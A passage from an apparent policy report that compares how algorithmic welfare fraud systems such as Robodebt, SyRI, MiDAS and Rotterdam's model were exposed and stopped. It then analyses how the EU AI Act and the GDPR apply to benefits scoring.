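Amsterdam found the faults in Smart Check during a pilot because it had set out to look for them, and it stopped the model within months. Most of the welfare systems that did serious damage ran for years before anyone stopped them. We can compare their histories by asking what each system did, who first showed the harm, how long it had been running by then, and what ended it. In the Netherlands and Australia, official overseers noticed problems fairly early, but the agencies kept using the systems.

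### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents cover the rest. For most of the 2010s, a parent who could not document their full share lost the entire allowance for the year. Someone who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €300 of their share had to repay all €10,000. If officials decided that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused a payment plan based on what the family could afford.

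From 2013 a machine learning model scored applications to help officials choose whom to check, and for some years its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Lighthouse Reports notes that the extent of the model's role in the scandal remains unclear, and no official error rate exists for it. The all-or-nothing rule caused the financial damage and would have ruined families however officials had selected them.

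In August 2017, the National Ombudsman reported on the harm to 232 families whose payments the authority had stopped in 2014. He found that the authority had treated them unfairly and recommended compensation, which it did not pay. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws, two members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the families kept pressing the issue. Appeals were little help, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. It then decided that the law had allowed a proportionate demand.

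In December 2020, the parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") criticised legislators and judges as well as tax officials. The government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, with a basic payment of €30,000 each. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory and unlawful use of nationality, but by then the tax authority had already stopped using the model.

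This case suggests that binding law is not enough. The families had a statute, a right of appeal and an ombudsman, but for years the courts interpreted the statute in the way that hurt them most.

### SyRI and the student grants

SyRI let Dutch ministries, municipalities and other bodies pool their data on residents to look for fraud. As van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe it, a separate agency replaced the names with codes, compared the records with a risk model, and restored the identities of those who looked suspicious. It then sent their files to the social affairs ministry for closer examination. The government kept the model secret but gave a few examples of what counted as suspicious, such as two people who claim to live apart but seem to live together, or a bank balance that rises sharply within a year.

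In 2014, before SyRI had a proper legal basis, the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, criticised the proposals because they hardly limited the personal data that SyRI could collect. The government largely ignored them, and parliament passed the legislation without debate. Six organisations, including the country's largest trade union federation, later took the state to court.

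The government refused to explain SyRI's risk model even to the judges. They could still rule against the government in February 2020 because they were assessing the legislation, which allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data. They did not need to show that the model had picked the wrong people. The secrecy counted against the government because nobody could verify that the intrusion on privacy was justified. The government did not appeal, and the public still doesn't know how often SyRI flagged someone who had done nothing wrong.

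DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, used a much simpler profile. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and from 2012 DUO used fixed criteria to choose whose living arrangements to check. Students scored higher if they were younger, attended vocational education or lived close to their parents. Inspectors might then visit the address and question the neighbours. The criteria did not mention ethnicity, but students from migrant families met them more often.

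Journalists from Investico, the broadcaster NOS and a higher education press agency published the first strong evidence of this in June 2023, when the profile had been in use for about 11 years. Lawyers who had defended students against DUO told them that nearly all of those students had a migrant background. The minister suspended the profile. DUO then hired the accounting firm PwC, which reported in March 2024 that the checks had indirectly discriminated, and the minister apologised. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

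PwC's work doesn't qualify as a third-party audit under the stricter definition, because the agency under examination paid for it. It still led to compensation, probably largely because the journalists had already made the accusation public and the profile was no longer in use. A flattering or unpublished report would therefore have helped the minister very little. An audit that DUO had commissioned quietly in 2015 might have gone differently.

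DUO did not record students' origins, so it could not easily have made the comparison itself. The non-profit Algorithm Audit, also working for DUO, later obtained aggregate figures from the national statistics office and confirmed the pattern. An overseer with the right to request such figures could have made the comparison at any time in the previous decade.

### Rotterdam opens its model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 it ranked them with a model built with help from the consultancy Accenture, and each year it selected the highest scorers, 1,000 on average, for investigation. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, fluency in Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Some investigations involved only documents. In others, according to Lighthouse Reports, officials visited people's homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

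The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent more accurate than picking names at random. If random checks found problems in 14 files out of 100, for instance, checks guided by the model would find problems in 21, and the other 79 people investigated would have done nothing wrong. Its training data also included accidental breaches of the rules labelled as fraud.

Rotterdam's Court of Audit, an independent body that examines how the city is run, warned in 2021 that inputs such as fluency in Dutch could lead to discrimination. The city put the model on hold later that year. It says it did so because its own assessments had found bias it could not remove, so the audit may not have been the only reason. Lighthouse Reports found that the model's code already contained a test for whether particular groups were over-represented among the high scores, and the city confirmed that nobody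 had used it.

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports investigated later but in much more depth. They spent nearly two years on requests and negotiations before they obtained the code and the model. The city declined to hand over the training data, then accidentally disclosed it inside a file of charts, which allowed the journalists to run experiments. They made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. This isolated the effect of gender from the effects of traits correlated with it. Being female, young or a parent raised the score, as did poor Dutch.

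They could not say whether the higher scores were justified, because they had no figures on how often investigators found real violations in each group. Even so, they had better access than most official overseers get. They had asked dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam agreed, after it had stopped using the model.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, a system that compared claims with employers' records and could automatically find claimants guilty of fraud. Among other methods, it spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly across the weeks, so someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have been earning all along. MiDAS then put a multiple-choice questionnaire in the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked, and treated a failure to respond as grounds for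 a finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum, on top of repayment. A person who had received $2,000 could therefore owe $10,000, which the state could take from wages and tax refunds.

Lawyers for claimants noticed the sudden rise in accusations and sued in federal court in April 2015, 18 months after the launch. That summer the agency stopped letting the software make findings without staff involvement. It later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automatic findings and reversed 93 per cent of them. Estimates of the total number of people wrongly accused, including those whose cases involved some human review, reach about 40,000. Michigan's auditor general reported on the system only in 2016, after the worst part had ended.

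Compensation took far longer. The main claim against the state was settled for $20 million in 2024, according to the database that accompanies *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), which lists a case against the companies that supplied the software as still in progress. Although a 93 per cent error rate is unusually easy to prove, the settlement came about nine years after the first lawsuit.

### Robodebt, with an overseer watching

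Australia's Robodebt is the best test of third-party oversight among these cases, because an independent body with legal powers examined the scheme while it was running. The scheme continued for more than two years afterwards.

The scheme began as a pilot in 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The software took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove they had not under-reported, and demanded money if they couldn't.

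A casual worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. The software would average her A$26,000 over the whole year and count A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. To disprove this, she might need payslips from several years ago, since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year.

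The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. A 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

By the end of 2016, recipients of the letters and journalists had publicised the faults in averaging, and some critics suggested that averaging was unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation on his own initiative. The department that ran the scheme paused it in January 2017 to make improvements. In April the Ombudsman's report criticised aspects of the scheme but accepted that it was operating lawfully, and the scheme resumed.

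### What officials kept from the Ombudsman

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. At a meeting in January 2017, department officials did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary of the department, intentionally misled the Ombudsman by leaving the advice out of the reply to his first request.

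According to the findings of the Royal Commission into Robodebt, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, the department sent the Ombudsman the 2014 advice before he reported, but in a single document with a more favourable advice from 2017. The 2017 advice was wrong, and its author had written it under pressure. A covering explanation said that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal, and that the scheme had since changed so that it no longer needed new legislation. Both statements were false. The 2014 instructions to the lawyers would have shown this, but the department withheld them.

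The department that ran the scheme also hired PwC in 2017 to help with its operational problems. The Royal Commission found that the department paid the rest of PwC's fee without receiving the report, which was largely complete by then. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not find that anybody had acted corruptly. But the case shows that a client can pay for a second-party audit and never take delivery of the report, which in this case left the Ombudsman without a document he might have asked to see.

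### Which powers the Ombudsman lacked and which he didn't use

Deception explains only part of the outcome. By April 2017 the Ombudsman had two conflicting legal opinions on the most important question about the scheme. The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, neither commissioned an outside opinion nor recommended that the government get one. The Royal Commission called this a failure to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation", as The Canberra Times reports. The Commission also found that his report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" by including so little about its legality.

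The Ombudsman had stronger powers than the one he used. In its 2023 statement *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the office said it had requested the legal advice under section 8 of the Ombudsman Act, which covers ordinary requests, and complained that officials had not dealt with it in good faith. The Act also let him compel people to produce documents, and he could seek to have a disputed legal question referred to the tribunal that heard benefit appeals. A later Ombudsman told the Royal Commission that he would use all his powers where necessary. Using either of these powers would have been confrontational, and the office had reason to avoid confrontation because it depends on agencies' cooperation in thousands of smaller complaints.

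Other powers did not exist. The Commonwealth Ombudsman makes recommendations and cannot direct an agency to do anything, so even a damning report would not have stopped the letters by itself. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) show what else was missing:

- a legal duty on department heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman
- a further power to obtain information, like one that the auditor general has
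- a rule that a department's lawyers oversee its replies to the Ombudsman
- a log, kept by the Ombudsman, of what each side told the other

The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a body that could audit automated decisions for technical faults and fairness. It wanted independent experts to be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. An expert who read Robodebt's rules would have seen the problem quickly.

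The government acted on the first two items. Fellows explains in *Bills Digest No. 22, 2024-25* that the bill went beyond the Royal Commission's proposals in some respects. Parliament passed it in February 2025. Withholding reasonable facilities and assistance can now be an offence, according to The New Daily's *Stronger watchdog powers to prevent robodebt repeat* (2025). This makes concealment riskier, but it does not require an Ombudsman to get a second legal opinion or let him suspend a scheme while he waits for one.

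Nobody will face prosecution for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by Wilson, and by another official who had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It did not refer either case to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

### How Robodebt actually ended

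While the Ombudsman's report was shielding the scheme from criticism, claimants were winning appeals. From 2017, some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal decided that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department cancelled or recalculated the debts in those cases and did not challenge the reasoning. Since the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, other claimants could not rely on them, and the department kept averaging income. The Royal Commission recommended publishing first-level decisions that involve significant legal conclusions and setting up a system to bring them to senior officials' attention.

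Two women backed by Victoria Legal Aid took their cases to the Federal Court instead. During the litigation, the government asked its Solicitor-General for advice, and he confirmed in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone, and the court, with the government's agreement, declared one woman's debt invalid. That was nearly three years after the public criticism and five years after the department's own lawyers had seen the problem.

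It is hard to know whether the Ombudsman could have ended Robodebt in April 2017 if officials had been honest with him. Ministers might have resisted, because the scheme was supposed to save about A$1 billion. But a public finding that the scheme was probably unlawful would have given claimants' lawyers in 2017 roughly the same legal conclusion that the Solicitor-General gave the government in 2019. Instead, the department could use the report he published to answer its critics.

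### Universal Credit in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to look for fraud in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. One model examines requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. It flags risky requests for a member of staff to decide on.

DWP tested this model for fairness in February 2024. The public learned the result that December, after the charity Public Law Project requested the documents under freedom of information law and The Guardian reported on them. The analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity". The model wrongly selected people in some groups more often than others, based on age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP blacked out which groups fared worse, saying fraudsters could exploit the information. It had not tested for race or sex.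 It argued that the model raised no immediate concerns about discrimination because staff made the final decision.

The model's benefits seem modest. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter in which the department's top official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 requests that staff rejected after review. That is at most about £700 per rejected request. The quoted parts of the letter don't give the number of flagged requests that staff approved, which is needed to calculate a false discovery rate.

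In October 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition MP, asked for almost exactly the right numbers: how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion investigators had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It described planned savings of £14.6 billion but gave none of the numbers he had requested.

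Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model on live claims to choose which to review. The reviews check whether a claim is correct, and the department says staff will make all the decisions. Both statements can be true, because a "review" is not formally a fraud investigation and a flag sent to a member of staff is not a direct referral. These distinctions will matter little to a claimant who has to send in months of bank statements or risk losing the benefit.

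Britain's parliament, its press and requests under information law have together obtained a partly blacked-out analysis and a carefully worded denial. None of them can require DWP to publish error rates by group before it extends the test, when the figures would be most useful.

### What two larger studies add

Seven systems are too few to show what usually works. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) looked at 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against, from chatbots and facial recognition to benefits software. The researchers found cases through experts, web searches and three databases of AI incidents, and chose those with enough public information to reconstruct a timeline. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms in at least one place by the time the study was written.

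Owners chose to drop most of the 24 systems, often after press coverage. Two weeks after an Associated Press story, Oregon stopped a four-year pilot that scored reports of child abuse. Courts could compel owners who refused to drop a system, but those cases took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care an algorithm had cut worked about 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to get a settlement. Consumer products were dropped faster than software that organisations use on people, because consumers know they are dealing with a product and can complain publicly. Algorithms were also harder to remove when other parts of a bureaucracy depended on them.

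Claimants don't see their welfare scores, and an agency may have cut the staff who used to do the work. The study gives some support for telling the public about a system before it goes live, since some owners dropped their plans at that stage.

Stopping a system rarely repaired the harm it had done. In most cases where a system was abandoned after launch, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had reopened past decisions. An Arkansas settlement paid $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in the same position. The Dutch and Australian repayments were exceptions, and came after the scandals had become national political issues.

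Stewart's dataset addresses the narrower question of what separates successful legal challenges from failed ones. It contains 168 cases from 2012 to 2025, found in legal databases, regulators' records and earlier surveys. Among the 120 finished cases, challengers won 101 of the 109 where they had obtained some evidence about how the system behaved, and 1 of the 11 where they had not. Good explanations made no visible difference. Four challengers received detailed reasons for the decision but no way to test them, and all four lost. On this evidence, telling Ana that her score was 0.87 and listing the main factors would help her little unless her lawyer could also check the register entry or compare her with other claimants.

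Among the 30 cases about government benefits, all 20 finished cases with access to evidence succeeded, against one of three without. Stewart says these rates almost certainly reflect selection, because lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove and a strong case may persuade a judge to order disclosure. One person did all the coding, and some of it is doubtful. Three lost cases that the text discusses as examples of access appear in the database as having none. SyRI appears with full access, although the Dutch government kept the risk model from the judges. Moving SyRI to the other column would raise the success rate without access from 1 in 11 to 2 in 12, leaving the general pattern in place, but the case shows that a court can sometimes hold secrecy against the government. Johnson and colleagues also wrongly describe SyRI as having falsely accused thousands of people, which sounds more like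 the childcare scandal.

Stewart proposes letting people test a system by submitting altered versions of their own file, much as an auditor with black-box access would. For fraud detection, only licensed representatives could do this, to keep fraudsters from learning the rules.

Neither study can show how often oversight prevents harm, because both start from cases that became public disputes. Suppose auditors examined 100 welfare systems and got 90 of them corrected before anyone received a wrong demand. Those 90 would lead to no lawsuits or incident database entries, so researchers would find only the 10 failures. They would find the same 10 if auditors had examined only those 10 systems and corrected none. Robodebt shows that an independent overseer can fail badly, but it is weak evidence about how often overseers fail.

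### The cases side by side

No overseer ordered any of these systems to stop. Where an official body gave the first clear warning, the time until the system stopped depended on whether the agency chose to heed it. Rotterdam's system stopped a few months after the warning, and SyRI stopped more than five years after.

| System | People or money | Who first showed the problem | How long it had run by then | What ended it |
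|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits: reclaimed a whole year's allowance over small gaps | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims | National Ombudsman, 2017 | About 3 years after the payments he examined had stopped | Press, MPs and a change of course by the highest administrative court |
| SyRI: linked official records to flag possible fraud | Number of people wrongly flagged unknown | Data protection authority and Council of State, 2014 | Warnings came before the legislation took effect | Court judgment, 2020 |
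| Rotterdam: ranked welfare recipients by risk | About 1,000 people selected a year | City Court of Audit, 2021 | About 4 years | The city's own decision, 2021 |
| DUO: chose students for checks on where they lived | €61 million for more than 10,000 students | Journalists, 2023 | About 11 years | The minister, days after publication |
| MiDAS: found claimants guilty of fraud automatically | 93% of 22,427 reviewed findings reversed; $20 million settlement | Claimants' lawyers, 2015 | About 18 months | The agency, under pressure from a lawsuit |
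| Robodebt: inferred debts from averaged income | More than A$750 million from 381,000 people | Claimants and journalists, 2016 (government lawyers had warned internally in 2014) | About 18 months | Federal Court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice, 2019 |
| Universal Credit advances: flags risky requests for staff | About 7,000 requests rejected in 3 years | The department's own analysis, public after an information request in 2024 | About 2 years | DWP has announced no end to it |

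## How far has European law turned the principles into duties?

Once the EU AI Act fully applies, an authority in each member state will be able to order a benefits agency to stop using a scoring system. But only the organisation that built the system has to check it against the Act before it goes into use. If Ana lives in an EU country, neither rule affects her agency yet. The duties for benefits systems start on 2 December 2027, and an agency that already uses such a system may have until 2 August 2030.

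These dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and their presidents signed the text on 8 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May, which doesn't match the official text. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the whole Act with the changes marked.

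### Is a benefits score high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk because they can seriously affect people's rights. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The inclusion of others acting for public authorities matters in Denmark, where a company does the benefits authority's work. Lawmakers included these systems because claimants typically depend on the benefits and are vulnerable in relation to the authority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*.

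The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) class a system that flags applications for possible fraud as high-risk even if a human takes over after the flag, because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay or refusal. Ana's agency might argue that its score only picks files for a caseworker and doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility, but the score would still be high-risk under these guidelines. They also cover checks made after the first decision, including those that lead to a demand for repayment. Their list of essential benefits includes housing benefits but not tax remission, so a government that supports poor families through lower tax bills could perhaps run a similar score outside point 5(a).

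The law is more lenient with banks. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) explains that a system for evaluating creditworthiness is not classed as high-risk if its main purpose is to detect financial fraud. Point 5(a) has no such exception for benefit fraud.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) were still a draft when the consultation closed in June 2026. According to the document, even a final version would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

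Article 6(3) exempts some systems that fall within Annex III but pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It may do so if the system only:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement
- prepares material for somebody else's assessment

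This exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their finances, behaviour or reliability. Giving Ana's claim a score of 0.87 for the likelihood of an error is profiling, so her agency's model is high-risk even if its provider disagrees. McCann FitzGerald lists tools that could still be exempt, such as one that translates applications or summarises medical reports for a case handler.

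The data matching that caused Ana's trouble is a harder case. The Commission's examples of exempt tools include one that checks job applicants' professional accreditations against official registers and reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed". An agency could say that its software does the same with addresses. The better answer is probably that the matching is part of the same system as the score it feeds, and that a mismatch that triggers an investigation influences the decision anyway. But an agency that ran the matching as a separate tool would have some basis for claiming the exemption.

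All of this assumes that the software is an AI system. A one-line rule may not be one, although the 2026 amendment includes a category for "symbolic AI" and expert systems, so lawmakers evidently expect the Act to cover some rule-based software. Even Cnaf's score might be disputed, because separate Commission guidelines from 2025 place some uses of logistic regression, the method Cnaf uses, outside the definition. But the Commission's 2026 draft treats a score that predicts benefit fraud as high-risk, without specifying the type of model.

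The draft adds the condition that the score must not be social scoring. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the ban on that practice took effect in February 2025. It applies when a score based on people's behaviour or characteristics leads to harmful treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from. An agency that scored claimants on their social media posts would seriously risk breaching the ban.

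### Duties of the provider

The company that built Ana's model will have to run a risk management process covering foreseeable harm to people's rights (Article 9). It must test the model against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system to record events automatically. It must also tell the agency how accurate the model is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Staff must be able to override the model or stop it.

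These duties are much more specific than the OECD principles. The company would have to record that the training files came only from past investigations, and a regulator could later ask what the company had done about it.

The Act, though, leaves the same questions about fairness open as the guidelines did. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. It doesn't say how to measure fairness or how large a gap between groups is acceptable, so the provider still decides both, at least until a court or an authority disagrees.

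Article 10 is also mainly about the data used to build and test a model, whereas Ana's problem was a wrong entry in the data the model received in use. Article 26 requires the agency to make sure that those data are "relevant and sufficiently representative", as far as it controls them. The entry, her brother's old address, was relevant to her claim but incorrect.

The amendment did remove one obstacle to testing for discrimination. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to agencies that use such systems, if the processing is strictly necessary and they follow a list of safeguards. An agency that has never recorded ethnicity, like DUO in the Netherlands, would still need to find the data, and the article does not require it to do so. One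 safeguard forbids giving other parties access to the sensitive data. This protects claimants, but it could prevent an outside auditor from repeating the agency's test unless another law gives the auditor access.

### Duties of the agency

Ana's agency must assign trained people with real authority to oversee the system, and must keep its logs for at least six months. That would be somewhat better than the practice of Denmark's benefits authority, which overwrites its records of high-risk cases, but six months of logs might not cover the eight months of Ana's alleged debt. The agency must also tell Ana and other claimants that it uses a high-risk AI system to make or assist decisions about them.

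Before first using the system, the agency has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. It describes:

1. the process in which it will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. which groups of people the system is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them
5. how staff will oversee the system
6. what will happen if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

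The agency then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but nobody has to approve them. The procedure resembles the expert group's 2020 questionnaire, except that the agency can't skip it and a regulator receives a copy. The European Commission's AI Office will supply a template, possibly as an automated tool. Since the amendment, an agency can refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of writing the same thing twice. This is sensible if the earlier assessment was good, but it also lets an agency reuse one that was a formality.

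Skipping the assessment may also carry little risk. The Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for a list of breaches, but Article 27 isn't on the list, so any penalty depends on national law.

Registration looks more promising. The provider must enter the system in a public EU database, and a public agency must enter its own use of it, with a summary of its impact assessment (Article 49). Journalists and auditors would no longer have to discover by accident that a scoring system exists. Providers that rely on the Article 6(3) exemption must register too. Lawmakers kept that requirement, which the Commission had proposed dropping, but deleted some of the information the entry must contain, including the short summary of why the provider considers its system exempt. A regulator can still demand the provider's full reasoning, but a journalist can't.

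Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an agency bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Ana could ask about her repayment demand, but the agency might reply that it based the demand on the investigator's findings and not on her score. Even a good explanation might not help her much without a way to test it, as Stewart's cases suggest.

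### The provider assesses itself

A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. For some products, such as many medical devices, the assessment must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. One might expect the same requirement for software that can cause a family to lose its income.

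Under Article 43 of the AI Act, biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the only uses listed in Annex III that can require assessment by a notified body, which is an independent assessor. Even their providers can often avoid this by applying official standards in full. For every other use on the list, including benefits, the provider assesses its own system through a procedure called internal control. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration that the system complies and applies the CE marking.

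This is a first-party audit. If Ana's agency writes its own software, it becomes the provider as well as the deployer, so the same organisation certifies the tool for finding overpayments and employs the staff who want to recover them. A CE marking on the model would show only that its maker considers it lawful, though Ana could easily mistake it for outside approval.

Lawmakers explained the choice in Recital 125 of the Act. They reasoned that professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but that systems like these pose different kinds of risk, so it was appropriate to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it also said that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate, and that internal checks combined with strong enforcement afterwards would be a reasonable solution.

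The shortage of expertise was real. The UK government reached a similar view of its own market in 2025, and experience in testing lifts does not teach someone to find discrimination in a benefits model. But the shortage is a less convincing reason to exempt benefits systems specifically. Europe has far fewer benefits agencies than companies selling recruitment software, so a requirement limited to those agencies would need fewer auditors. Many countries also already have a court of audit with experience of examining them. The Commission can still extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it do so by a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission must consider, among other things, whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

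Self-assessment makes technical standards more important, because providers need something to assess themselves against. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then publishes them in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission asked for standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development, so providers had no official method for checking their training data for bias.

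Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that providers can comply with the Act without standards. She considers the member states' failure to set up their enforcement bodies an even more substantial cause of delay than the lack of standards, because the Act cannot apply without anyone to enforce it.

### What authorities can do afterwards

On paper, market surveillance authorities will be stronger than almost any overseer in the welfare cases. The Act requires them to be independent and impartial. They can demand a provider's documentation and its training and test data, as well as the source code if other methods have proved insufficient. If a system breaches the Act, they can require the provider or the agency to correct it or take it out of use, whereas Australia's Ombudsman had no power to stop Robodebt. They can also act against a system that complies with the Act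 but still endangers people's rights.

That is third-party oversight in the full sense, but it has a large gap because no authority has to examine any particular benefits system, before or after it goes into use. Anyone can complain, and the authority must take complaints into account, but claimants will often not know what to complain about. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, normally within 15 days of learning of them. This helps only if the provider notices what happened and recognises it as a breach.

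Article 77 gives equality bodies, data protection authorities and other public bodies that protect rights their own powers. Since the amendment, they request documents produced under the Act from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or agency if necessary, "without undue delay". They can still ask an agency directly where other laws allow it. If the documents don't settle whether someone's rights were breached, the rights body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. For a benefits score, Article 77 is probably the most useful route in the Act, because an equality body has a reason to ask about single parents and the market surveillance authority can make the provider answer.

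If a company builds a benefits tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises the company and may appoint independent external auditors to help. A national authority still supervises the agency.

Fines on companies can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches of the high-risk rules. Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far fines apply to public bodies. Ana's agency might therefore face none, though an order to stop using the model would probably affect its managers more than a fine.

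### When the duties start

Lawmakers attributed the delay to missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities. They moved the start date for Annex III systems back sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The start date for a benefits agency depends on when its system first came into use.

| The system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
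| Came into use before 2 December 2027, design not significantly changed since | By 2 August 2030 |
| Came into use before that date, with a significant design change afterwards | From the change |
| New on or after 2 December 2027 | Immediately |

FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply. A private company's older system can remain exempt indefinitely if its design stays the same. But according to the amendment's recitals, the deadline depends on when a product was first sold, not when each copy was. If a company first sells a scoring system in November 2027, an agency that buys the same unchanged product in 2029 still has until August 2030 to comply. An agency that doubts its model would pass therefore has a reason to launch it early. Cnaf's new score came into use in January 2026, so unless Cnaf changes the design significantly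 after the 2027 date, France's most contested benefits system could run for four and a half years before it has to comply.

Lawmakers postponed part of the Act, but not the right to an explanation. That right applies only to high-risk systems, though, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk starts in December 2027, so a claimant would have difficulty using the right before then.

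### The law that already applies

Older law protects claimants better than the long wait suggests. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and it covers any automated processing of personal data, including a one-line rule. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. This requirement, which is not specific to AI, fits Ana's case most directly.

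Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A repayment demand that no official has looked at fits this description. One exception, however, allows a government to authorise such decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards.

The score is less straightforward, because a caseworker makes the final decision. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the borrower could otherwise be left without an explanation, because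 the bank didn't know how the score worked and the credit agency would not have to explain it.

It is unclear whether this reasoning covers benefits. A benefits agency often both produces the score and makes the decision, so the gap that worried the Court may not exist. A court would also have to accept that being investigated affects someone as significantly as being refused a loan, which seems reasonable if the agency suspends payments during the investigation. The answer depends too on how strongly caseworkers rely on the score, which is already in dispute in the Cnaf case. The judgment at least makes it harder for an agency to dismiss objections by saying that a human makes the final decision.

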